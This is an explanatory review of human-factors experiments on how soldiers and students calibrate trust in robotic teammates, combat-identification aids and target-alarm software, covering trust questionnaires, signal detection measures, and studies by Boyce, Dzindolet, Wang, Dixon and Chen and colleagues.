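# Soldiers' trust in robotic teammates: what the experiments found

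## What the experiments measure and how

Researchers who study soldiers' trust in robots examine how soldiers decide whether to act on what a machine tells them. The machine may be a small vehicle that travels with an infantry squad, or software that recommends a route or picks out possible targets. The US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) has run many of the experiments. One of its reports, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), opens with an example of such a decision. A soldier is on patrol in woodland with a small display fixed to his body armour. The display flashes a message that, according to data from the squad's unmanned ground vehicle, mortars recently hit the path ahead and another route runs under a ledge of rock. The soldier waves the squad onto the other route.

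Boyce and colleagues invented that scene for an experiment in which 45 college students sat at a computer and watched an icon of the vehicle move across a map. The soldier's problem is still realistic, because he cannot see the mortar damage from where he stands and may lead the squad somewhere worse if the message is wrong.

### Trust and dependence

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Boyce and colleagues adopt this definition. Dependence is the behaviour, as when the soldier takes the other path. Lee and See call this behaviour reliance, but researchers who study alarms use "reliance" only for taking no precaution while the machine is silent. They call acting on an alarm "compliance". The term "dependence"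 covers both reliance in this narrower sense and compliance.

Trusting a machine is different from following it, because other things besides trust affect whether people follow it. A soldier may trust a robot but have no time to consult it, or doubt it but follow it anyway because he is too busy to work out a route himself. Lee and See also report that operators who trust themselves more than the machine tend to take manual control. In one experiment they describe, the automation's performance was derived from the participants' own, so it performed exactly as well as they did, but they still had more confidence in themselves.

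Overtrust is trust greater than the machine's performance warrants, and it leads people to accept the machine's errors. Disuse is rejecting or ignoring a machine that would have helped. Lee and See give civilian examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

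Raising trust would have helped in the paper mills but done harm on the ship. The designer wants trust calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the machine can do, and Lee and See advise designing for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) apply this to their own proposal in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, the report that set out ARL's scheme for what a robot's display should reveal. They do not expect trust to rise when a display reveals more, because if it reveals that the robot is unreliable, trust ought to fall.

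Experimenters have not always kept to this. A year later Boyce and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2014 report, tested whether a more revealing display would raise trust, and counted a rise as support for the design. Their participants watched and answered questions but had no advice to accept or refuse, so the experiment could not show whether higher trust would lead to better decisions.

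### Four outcomes

Suppose a robot gives advice 100 times and is right 80 times, and two soldiers each accept its advice 80 times. Soldier A has some sense of when the robot is wrong, perhaps because he knows that its sensors fail in dense brush, and he accepts 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Soldier B accepts at random, so on average he accepts 64 of the right recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones.

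| Outcome | Soldier A | Soldier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 76 | 64 |
| Accepts wrong advice (overtrust) | 4 | 16 |
| Rejects right advice (disuse) | 4 | 16 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 16 | 4 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 92 | 68 |

A researcher who recorded only how often each man accepted the robot's advice would find no difference between them, and might even praise both, since they accepted 80 percent of the advice and the robot was right 80 percent of the time. Yet Soldier B would have done better to accept everything, which would have given him 80 correct decisions. His caution is better only if accepting wrong advice does more than four times as much harm as rejecting right advice, because he avoids 4 wrong acceptances but makes 16 wrong rejections. That can well be true in combat, if accepting wrong advice leads to mortar fire and rejecting right advice leads only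 to a detour.

Chen and colleagues sort decisions in the same way and borrow the terms of signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes. They call accepting right advice a hit and accepting wrong advice a false alarm. The usual measure of the ability to tell right advice from wrong is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Soldier A has a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. Soldier B's rates are both 80 percent, so his d′ is zero.

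In one sense both soldiers are calibrated, since each soldier's overall willingness to accept the robot's advice matches its overall record. Lee and See use a separate term, temporal specificity, for trust that changes with a machine's ability from moment to moment, which Soldier B lacks. Chen and colleagues don't make this distinction and treat each correct acceptance or rejection as a sign of calibrated trust. They also list an outcome missing from the table, in which a person rightly rejects bad advice but then makes a bad choice of their own. If an experiment scores only the final decision, the results won't distinguish this person from one who followed the robot's bad advice.

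### Asking people about trust

Most experiments measure trust by questionnaire. The most common one, usually known by Jian's name, comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in a journal in 2000. The team first had seven graduate students of linguistics or English pick out the words related to trust from a long list. Another 120 people at the university rated 96 words for how closely they related to trust or distrust, and 30 more compared 30 of those words in pairs, 435 pairs in all. The team then grouped the words that people had judged similar and wrote 12 statements based on the groups. Five statements express distrust ("I am wary of the system") and seven express a favourable view ("The system is dependable"). Respondents rate each statement from 1, "not at all",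 to 7, "extremely".

Nobody in those three studies rated a machine that they had worked with. Jian and colleagues knew this and called for a test of whether people's use of a system and their ratings of it fall together as the system gets worse. The expert reviewers of the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) still find it unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements, as opposed to the words, while the scale was being developed. *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original form biases answers towards the favourable end. A high average is therefore weak evidence of trust by itself. Differences between groups that filled in the same form are more reliable, provided the bias is equal in all of them. Agreement with one item, "I am familiar with the system", will probably rise over an afternoon's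 use however badly the machine performs.

Kristin Schaefer's human-robot trust scale, from her 2013 dissertation, has 40 items and a 14-item short form. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) gives the stem that the items share, "What % of the time will this robot be…" The endings include "dependable", "reliable" and "unresponsive", but also "friendly" and "pleasant". Percentages are useful for studying calibration. If a person expects the robot to be reliable 95 percent of the time and it is right 80 percent of the time, researchers can compare the two figures. There is no true figure to compare for "friendly", and a total score mixes the two kinds of item. The database entry also notes that Schaefer's 2016 paper on the scale does not define trust.

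Boyce and colleagues gave both questionnaires, in altered or shortened form, to the same 45 students before and after the task. Each student saw one of three displays: the robot's current status only, status plus the hazards and advantages of the terrain, or all of this plus projections and uncertainty. The change in trust differed significantly between displays on the modified Jian scale (p = 0.045, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05) but not on Schaefer's scale (p = 0.677). On both scales, average trust rose by three to four points with the second display and hardly changed or fell slightly with the others.

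So the disagreement may come less from the questionnaires than from having only 15 people per display. After the students had seen a picture of the robot but before the task began, the group with the middle display already scored almost ten points higher than the status-only group on Schaefer's scale. That gap was larger than any later change. Boyce and colleagues say the results serve better as a pilot for later work.

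### Counting what people do

Researchers can instead watch behaviour and record how often people accept right and wrong advice, how long they take, and how often they check the advice against other information before acting. In a dissertation at the University of Central Florida, Wright (2016) had participants supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles with the help of RoboLeader, software that recommends route changes. In one version of the task, RoboLeader proposed six changes per scenario, four of which were right. Participants could use other reports about events along the route to spot the two bad proposals.

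Counts of this kind fill in all four cells of the table above, which no questionnaire can do, but they do not show why a person ended up in a cell. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, looked at eye movements as well as responses. When the software gave no reasons, participants were probably complacent, accepting its proposals without much scrutiny. When it gave the most information, they were more likely overwhelmed and unable to put it all together. Either state can lead a person to accept a wrong proposal, but a complacent person needs a reason to look harder, while an overwhelmed one needs less to look at.

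Checking is no easier to interpret. A person who rarely checks the machine may overtrust it, or may have sensibly decided that checking takes more attention than the occasional error justifies. Lee and See mention the second explanation for why people miss failures in automation. A missed failure therefore does not prove overtrust. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to know how serious each kind of error is, which in a laboratory depends on the instructions.

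### A typical experiment

In most of these studies the robot follows a script. In Boyce and colleagues' experiment, the robot's icon moved along a preset path that participants could not change, through six scenarios in the same order for everyone. Because everyone meets the same errors at the same points, researchers can attribute differences between groups to the display. They also know which advice was wrong, which a field commander may never find out.

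A script has to set the timing and predictability of a robot's errors as well as their number. Lee and See's review found that early failures have a lasting effect, so people trust a machine less if it starts badly and improves than if it starts well and gets worse. A small fault with unpredictable effects can also lower trust more than a large, constant one. People may therefore trust two robots quite differently even if both are right 80 times in 100, depending on when the errors occur and whether they are predictable.

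Many experiments add a second task. RoboLeader's users had to communicate with their command and watch for threats while judging its proposals. Without a second task, an experiment may miss overtrust. In the studies that Lee and See review, people whose only job was to monitor the automation caught almost all of its failures, whereas people with several tasks and a highly reliable machine caught fewer. Researchers found the same results when they repeated the work with experienced pilots and with faults that were realistically rare.

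Because soldiers have limited attention, researchers usually measure workload too, most often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, participants rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, then their own performance, effort and frustration. A display can improve decisions and still be too much to read in a firefight, and Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen. Boyce and colleagues gave the NASA-TLX after every scenario and a shorter rating in the middle of each one, and neither showed a significant difference between displays. Each display was tested with 15 people who had nothing to do but watch and answer questions, so this is weak evidence that the extra information would not increase the workload of a soldier on patrol.

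*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), a technical report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, still uses this design to examine how transparency and the handover of control affect workload, trust and situational awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). Researchers usually test situational awareness by interrupting the task with questions. Boyce and colleagues, for example, asked which of the robot's resources had last run down and why. A good answer shows that the person has understood the display, but a person can understand a robot well and still follow it when it is wrong.

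## Aids that tell friend from foe

Combat identification means working out whether a person or vehicle in view is a friend, an enemy or neither. A soldier who gets this wrong may kill someone on his own side or let an enemy fire first. Psychologists were testing machines that help with this task around 2000, well before ARL's experiments on robots in the squad. They found people refusing aids that were better at it than they were, and also accepting wrong answers from aids.

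### The camouflaged soldier

Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University in Oklahoma, Linda Pierce, Hall Beck and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments. Students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. A supposed detector also gave an answer, and the researchers controlled how often it was right.

In the team's 2001 study, published in *Military Psychology*, 91 students each viewed 226 slides, some without help and some with an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. At all three levels of accuracy, students accepted the aid's wrong answers more often than they rejected its right ones.

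A year later the team reported nearly the opposite. *The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task* (2002) covers three experiments with nearly 275 Cameron students. The most telling measure came after about 200 slides, when students chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count toward a small reward for correct answers on a few slides drawn at random. Where the aid was the better of the two, it had made about half as many errors as the student. Most students still chose their own answers, even when they had just seen both error totals. A student who had made 40 errors in 200 slides, for example, would have been choosing an 80 percent chance of being right on each slide over the aid's chance of about 90 percent.

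The two papers measure different things. On a single slide, a student who has seen no soldier and isn't sure has little evidence against the aid's answer. The choice at the end of a session depends on the student's general opinion of the aid, and by then the student has seen it make many mistakes. In the ARL report *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) call the basis of this choice perceived utility. People compare how reliable they think the machine is with how reliable they think they are, and they can misjudge either.

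In the 2002 paper, students rated automated aids above human ones, yet they were more likely to reject a good automated aid than a good human one. The team attributes much of this to people expecting a machine to be nearly perfect, which makes its errors stand out more than a person's. But students also preferred their own judgment to either kind of aid, which high expectations of machines cannot explain. In a later study by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, people screening X-ray images received simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They often rejected good advice from both. Overconfidence in their own judgment is probably at least part of the reason.

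### Telling people why the aid errs

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, used the slides again in three more studies with Cameron students. At first the students thought the aid was trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. The explanation was that the detector responded to human-like shapes, which other things in a landscape sometimes have. Students who knew this trusted the aid more and depended on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

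Explaining why an aid makes errors can therefore correct disuse of a good aid but cause overtrust in a poor one. How much this matters depends on how inaccurate the poor aid is. Suppose a student gets 80 slides in 100 right, a good aid makes half as many errors (90 right) and a poor aid makes twice as many (60 right). Suppose also that, with either aid, an explanation persuades an extra 30 students in every 100 to choose the aid's answers over their own. With the good aid, each of those students gains 10 correct answers per 100 slides, which raises the average over all students by 3. With the poor aid, each loses 20, and the average falls by 6. Under these assumptions, explaining the errors improves the average score only if students have the good aid more than two-thirds of the time.

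Explanations may still improve calibration. A student given this one could have distrusted the detector on slides full of trunks and shadows. But the reward choice covered slides drawn at random, and students had to rely on all of the aid's answers or none of them. Even a student who had worked out exactly when the detector failed could not have used that knowledge in the choice. The 2003 result shows that giving people a reason for a machine's errors makes them more willing to depend on it overall. ARL's later work on robots that explain their own advice could take up the separate question of whether people can use such a reason to tell right answers from wrong ones.

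In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) had 41 participants search for targets with an imperfect aid. The researchers described the aid as either an expert or a novice, and it gave its confidence as 75, 50 or 25 percent. Participants were more willing to follow the expert aid when its confidence was high. A confidence figure can differ from one answer to the next, unlike a general explanation for errors, so people can use it to decide which answers to follow. This helps only if the aid is right more often when its stated confidence is higher.

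### What "unknown" means

The aids that armies have tried to build for individual soldiers work differently from the detector at Fort Sill. The soldier points his rifle at someone and sends a coded signal. If that person wears a working transponder, it returns a code and the aid shows "friend". If nothing comes back, the aid shows "unknown".

A "friend" reading is almost certainly correct, unless an enemy has captured a transponder. "Unknown" means only that the aid received no code back, so the target could be an enemy, a civilian, an ally whose army uses other equipment, or a comrade with a flat battery. Soldiers who read "unknown" as "enemy" will sometimes shoot a friend. But if they ignore the reading, they lose useful evidence, because most friends send the code and enemies almost never do.

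Bayes' rule gives the strength of the clue. Let *p* be the share of enemies among the people a soldier might aim at, and *f* the share of friends whose transponders fail. If everyone present is either a friend or an enemy, and no enemy has a transponder, then

P(enemy | "unknown") = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

| Share of enemies present | "Unknown" is an enemy if 25% of transponders fail | "Unknown" is an enemy if 50% fail |
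|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 18% |
| 25% | 57% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% | 67% |
| 80% | 94% | 89% |

The equipment is the same in every row of each column. On a range with equal numbers of friends and enemies, a soldier can learn that "unknown" usually means an enemy. A soldier who assumes the same on a patrol where only one person in ten is an enemy will be wrong about more than two-thirds of the people marked "unknown". Civilians make "unknown" an even weaker sign of an enemy, because they carry no transponders. Among 10 enemies, 60 friends and 30 civilians, with a quarter of the transponders failing, the aid would show "unknown" for 55 people, and only 10 of them (18 percent) would be enemies.

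A designer can learn *f* by testing the equipment, but *p* varies with the place and the day. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, a later article on targets over the horizon, argues that an identification system must convey its uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its user. A rifle aid that shows only "unknown" does not distinguish among the three.

### Stating the reliability and displaying it

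Researchers at the University of Toronto and Defence Research and Development Canada, the Canadian military's research agency, studied how people respond when an aid answers "unknown". Their work was part of a larger programme, which Bryant summarised at its close in *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009). In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 students, rather than serving infantry, identify and shoot at figures in a simulated battlefield, with and without an aid. When the aid answered "unknown", the figure was an enemy 67 percent of the time in one condition and 80 percent in another. Every participant experienced both conditions, but the researchers told only half of them the percentages.

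These percentages describe only the "unknown" replies. With equal numbers of friends and enemies, they correspond to transponders that fail half the time and a quarter of the time. Because the "friend" replies are all correct, someone who treated every "unknown" as an enemy and every "friend" as a friend would be right on 75 and 87.5 percent of all targets. Earlier reviewers of automation research concluded that an aid starts to do harm when its reliability falls below about 70 percent. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cautions that this figure combines a great variety of studies and needs more scrutiny before anyone applies it to target identification. The poorer aid in the Canadian experiment falls below 70 percent if only its "unknown" replies are counted, and above it if all targets are counted.

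Wang and colleagues measured response bias, a person's general readiness to shoot. They could not count how often people obeyed the aid, because "unknown" is not an instruction and participants could also see the figure themselves. People who take account of the aid should be readier to shoot after "unknown" than without an aid, and readier still when "unknown" is a stronger sign of an enemy.

Signal detection theory also gives the size of the ideal shift. A soldier should shoot when what he sees is more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend by at least the factor

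β = [P(friend | "unknown") / P(enemy | "unknown")] × [cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy].

Suppose that a soldier without an aid shoots 80 percent of enemies and 20 percent of friends, that both errors are equally bad, and that half the people present are enemies. His best policy when the aid gives "unknown" is as follows.

| | Without an aid | "Unknown" is an enemy 67% of the time | "Unknown" is an enemy 80% of the time |
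|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Enemies he shoots | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Friends with failed transponders he shoots | 20% | 33% | 49% |
| Friends he shoots, out of 50 | 10 | about 8 | about 6 |

The better aid protects friends as a group but more than doubles the danger to a friend whose transponder has failed. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, β for the better aid rises back to 1, and the soldier should shoot only 20 percent of friends with failed transponders. So it makes little sense to call dependence on such an aid appropriate without saying how bad each error is.

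Participants who were told the aid's reliability levels adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who were not. Trust in the aid's replies correlated with both belief in its reliability and dependence on it, but belief and dependence did not correlate with each other. Wang and colleagues had proposed that belief affects behaviour through trust. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because the study had only 24 participants, half of whom knew the true figures. The evidence for the effect of stating the reliability is stronger, because the researchers controlled who received the information.

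This result is compatible with the one from Fort Sill. Dzindolet and colleagues gave students a reason to excuse errors, and trust rose for good and bad aids alike. Wang and colleagues gave people a reliability figure that was lower for the worse aid, so they could adjust their behaviour by a different amount for each aid. But the figure was accurate only for the simulator's mix of friends and enemies. A soldier who applied the "80 percent" from training to the patrol with one enemy in ten would therefore rely far too much on the aid's "unknown" response.

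A display can update the reliability figure as conditions change. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) built four displays that showed both the aid's reply and its reliability. Two used a pie chart to show reliability, and two used a random mesh, a patch of scattered coloured dots whose mix of colours gave the proportion. One version of each combined identity and reliability in a single symbol, and the other showed them separately. Participants engaged targets in the simulator in one experiment and looked briefly at still scenes from it in the other. They depended on the aid more appropriately with the combined symbol, and they told friend from enemy better with the mesh than with the pie chart. *Beyond Identity* recommends using the mesh in a combined symbol. Such a display still needs a source for its estimate of *p*.

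Later laboratory work suggests that showing people more information would bring only modest gains. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether orange or blue dots dominated an image, with help from an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. People with the aid performed about as well as predicted by the two least efficient of seven statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions, and far below the ideal. An aid that gave graded answers helped no more than one that gave only one of two answers. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), however, greater transparency helped participants use advice more accurately. Feedback meant to correct their trust did not, either alone or added to the more transparent display.

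### Soldiers and image analysts

Some of these experiments tested military personnel. Timothy Kogler's thesis, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements* (2003), tested 12 military police soldiers firing M16A2 rifles on a live-fire range. They shot at three levels of visibility with no identification aid, with one that was 60 percent reliable and with one that was always right. The aid condition strongly affected how many friendly targets they shot (p < 0.001), and the size of the effect depended on visibility (p = 0.024). Neither factor significantly changed how many enemy targets they missed, though a study of 12 soldiers could easily miss a moderate effect. Using the aid added no practical delay, which Kogler had not expected. The targets did not shoot back, so a delay might still appear under fire.

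Experience does not seem to remove the shift in readiness that students show. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) had 12 expert analysts mark items in radar images with the help of software that flagged possible targets. When the software was more reliable, the analysts found more real targets but also marked more false ones. The researchers attribute this to the analysts being more willing to mark an item, and no better at telling targets from clutter. That may be worthwhile if someone else checks the marks before anyone acts on them. With an aid on a rifle, the same shift means that soldiers shoot at more friends as well as more enemies.

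The Canadian group turned to soldiers in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017). The aid highlighted human figures without identifying them as friend or foe. Jamieson told Motherboard, in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, that such a tool could help soldiers make better decisions, but no version was then ready for individual soldiers to carry. Twenty-eight soldiers therefore used a simulated one in an immersive virtual environment, by day and by night. In some conditions it was more likely to highlight enemies than friends, or the reverse, so a highlight gave a hint about which side a figure was on.

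The aid helped the soldiers detect figures, especially at night, and they identified highlighted figures more accurately than the rest. They also adjusted how readily they called a highlighted figure an enemy in the right direction for the aid's bias, but by less than the ideal amount. Reiner and colleagues suggest that telling soldiers about a known bias may help them identify figures, but soldiers would also need to know how common enemies are in the area. If an aid highlights 90 percent of enemies and 60 percent of friends, a highlighted figure is an enemy 60 percent of the time when friends and enemies are equally common, but only 14 percent of the time when one person in ten is an enemy.

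## Target alarms that err by false alarm or by miss

Aided target recognition (AiTR) is software that alerts an operator to possible targets. It typically scores how closely each object resembles a target and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some real targets score low and some harmless objects score high, so no threshold eliminates all errors. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both requires a better sensor or better software.

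### Moving the threshold

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, gave 70 adults from Dalhousie University in Canada a simulated aid that drew boxes around possible naval mines in sonar images. The researchers ran the aid at two thresholds without changing its ability to tell mines from other objects. With mines in half of the images, the aid's results per 100 images were as follows.

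| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked, out of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| Mines missed | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms on the 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Total errors | 17 | 17 |
| Chance of a mine if the aid marks the image | 87% | 79% |
| Chance of a mine if it does not | 20% | 12% |

The aid makes 17 errors and has a d′ of about 2 at either threshold. At the higher threshold, its alarms are more dependable but its silences are less so.

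Mines appear in far fewer than half of real sonar images. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* notes that naval operators often go through entire sets of sonar data without meeting a threat. Suppose that one image in 100 contains a mine. Lowering the threshold would still find 12 more of every 100 mines, but it would add 99 false alarms for each extra mine found, compared with one when half the images contain mines. About 4 percent of the marked images would contain a mine at the lower threshold, and about 6 percent at the higher one.

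Wickens and Colcombe observed in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007) that designers usually choose a low threshold because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. That is surely right for a mine, but the assumption doesn't account for how operators behave after the first few dozen false alarms.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, proposed the distinction between compliance with alarms and reliance on silence in papers published in 2001 and 2004. If the two behaviours are independent, false alarms should affect only compliance, and misses should affect only reliance. False alarms give people a reason to doubt alarms, so they respond late or not at all, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Misses give people a reason to doubt silence, so they keep checking for targets themselves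 and do worse at their other tasks.

Dixon and Wickens tested this in 2006 with pilots who flew a simulated drone while an audible alert helped them watch four gauges. More misses reduced only reliance, as predicted. More false alarms reduced compliance and seemed to reduce reliance too, but the experiment did not measure the second task precisely enough to show whether it did.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley ran a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a report that became a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A quarter had no aid, a quarter had a perfect one, and the rest had aids that were right 60 percent of the time and erred only by false alarm or only by miss. Over 80 trials, half of which included a gauge failure, the false-alarm-prone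 aid gave 40 hits and 32 false alarms, and the miss-prone aid gave 8 hits and 32 misses. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling failures from safe readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond, all failures | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to respond when the aid rightly raised an alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

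People with the miss-prone aid answered its few alarms as quickly as people with the perfect aid, so misses had not reduced their compliance. People with the false-alarm-prone aid took four times as long to answer, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still agreed with 93 percent of the true alarms and 35 percent of the false ones. While their aid was silent, they also kept the ball on target less well than people with the perfect aid (p < 0.01). Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, while misses damage only reliance.

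The evidence about reliance has another possible explanation. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so a participant who looked at the gauge during the silence at the start of a trial may just have been getting ready for a likely alarm, not doubting the silence. Dixon and colleagues doubt this, because people who had prepared should have decided faster, and these people decided more slowly. They also suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and so come to think less of the whole aid. The experiment shows that frequent false alarms hurt the second task but doesn't show why.

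Wickens and Colcombe used a less extreme threshold and found that more false alarms went with better performance on the second task, which was steering. Student pilots did this task while a cockpit display warned them of aircraft on a collision course. For 12 pilots, the display made 10 false alarms and 10 misses per 80 aircraft, and for another 12 it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The group with more false alarms steered more accurately and was much better at telling collision courses from safe ones (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89). They responded more slowly only in some conditions.

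Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain in accuracy. Some of it may come from differences between the pilots, since they compared two separate experiments. But the alarms in the second experiment were still right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid, so pilots who followed the more accurate alarms would look less often at false ones.

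### A gunner who also runs a robot

The US Army planned a combat vehicle with a commander, a driver and a gunner, and nobody to control the platoon's ground robot. An earlier ARL workload model suggested giving the robot to the gunner, but in some runs the simulated gunner then stopped looking for targets. ARL therefore ran an experiment on how imperfect AiTR would affect someone doing both jobs, reported in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008). Chen and Terrence published the work as a journal article in 2009.

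The participants were 24 students at the University of Central Florida, 12 for each type of alarm. Each student made three simulated drives of about 15 minutes, with 10 hostile targets and 10 civilians along each route. They had to fire on the hostile targets and report the civilians. When the aid detected a hostile target, a red dot on the screen and a vibration at the waist showed its direction. The aid never alerted students to civilians.

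At the same time, the students looked for other targets through a robot. On one drive, they only watched its video. On another, the robot drove itself, and they also examined still images and marked targets on a map. On the third, they steered the robot with a joystick and marked targets as well. A recorded voice asked them a question every 33 seconds throughout.

| | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
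|---|---|---|
| Hits | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 8 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 8 |
| Correct rejections | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of a target after an alarm | 56% | 100% |
| Chance of a target after silence | 0% | 44% |

Both aids are right 12 times in 20. Without an aid, the chance of a target is 50 percent. An alarm from the false-alarm-prone aid raises that chance by only six percentage points, and silence from the miss-prone aid lowers it by the same amount. The false-alarm-prone aid is always right when it is silent, and the miss-prone aid is always right when it sounds an alarm, but each of these responses occurs only twice in 20.

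These figures treat an alarm as a yes or no, but the gunner also learned from it which way to look. If he turned towards every alarm from the false-alarm-prone aid, he would face all 10 hostile targets and waste eight looks. The miss-prone aid would direct him to two targets and leave him to find the other eight himself. The false-alarm-prone aid therefore helps much more with hostile targets, even though the two aids are equally reliable.

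Over the three drives, students with the false-alarm-prone aid found an average of 66 percent of the hostile targets, and students with the miss-prone aid found 55 percent. Chen and Terrence do not report this difference as significant. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid could have done better by following every alarm. In an earlier experiment with an aid that made no errors, participants found more than 80 percent.

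The order was reversed for civilians. Students noticed an average of 36 percent of them with the false-alarm-prone aid and 49 percent with the miss-prone one. Someone whose aid never misses an enemy has less reason to search the scene, and so is less likely to notice civilians. Checking false alarms would also take time away from searching. Neither aid was consistently better for the robot task. When students steered the robot, they found 77 percent of its targets with the false-alarm-prone aid and 64 percent with the miss-prone one. When the robot drove itself, they found 64 and 74 percent, respectively.

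### Attentional control

Before the drives, the students filled in a 21-item questionnaire on perceived attentional control, meaning how well they thought they could focus and shift their attention. One item is "I can quickly switch from one task to another." Chen and Terrence split the students into low-scoring and high-scoring halves. These are the shares of hostile targets that each half found.

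| Perceived attentional control | Robot task | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Watching video | 82% | 60% |
| Low | Robot drives itself | 66% | 49% |
| Low | Steering the robot | 72% | 40% |
| High | Watching video | 74% | 62% |
| High | Robot drives itself | 47% | 60% |
| High | Steering the robot | 59% | 64% |

The effect of alarm type differed significantly between the low-scoring and high-scoring halves. Chen and Terrence think students with low scores depended on the aid in both conditions, which helped them when it seldom missed targets but hurt them when it often did. In their view, students with high scores preferred their own searching, so they ignored useful alarms from the aid prone to false alarms but found targets that the other aid missed. Chen and Terrence suggest that such differences could explain why earlier experiments disagreed about compliance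 and reliance.

But the low-scoring students may not have taken the lack of an alert from the miss-prone aid to mean that no target was there. They found 50 percent of the hostile targets when the aid pointed out only 20 percent, so they must have searched a good deal themselves. People who find it hard to do two things at once would miss targets while steering a robot even if they knew that the lack of an alert meant nothing. The experiment had no unaided group or record of eye movements, either of which could have distinguished reliance on the aid from lack of capacity.

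The groups were also very small. The analysis divided the students by spatial ability as well, which split 24 people into eight groups, two of them with only one member. One of these two students, with a low attentional control score and the false-alarm-prone aid, found every hostile target on all three drives. The other, with a high score and the miss-prone aid, found 83 percent.

The finding that misses hurt people with low scores holds up better than the finding that false alarms hurt people with high scores. If all eight groups count equally, as is usual for such a design, students with low scores found 83 percent of the targets with the false-alarm-prone aid and 49 percent with the miss-prone one, and students with high scores found 53 and 70 percent. If every student counts equally, the figures are 73 and 50 percent for low scores, and 60 and 62 percent for high scores. Chen and Terrence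 also report a significant difference of this kind for civilians, but their statistic (F = 3.60) is below the 4.49 needed for significance.

After the drives, the students rated their trust in the aid on a modified version of Jian's scale. The ratings of the low-scoring and high-scoring halves did not differ significantly. Chen and Terrence infer from the students' behaviour that the low-scoring half trusted the aid more. The ratings do not support this inference, but with only 24 students they cannot rule it out.

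Later work also finds only a loose link between trust and dependence. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study of people advised by an automated aid, found a correlation of 0.45 between rated trust and acceptance of the advice, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in acceptance.

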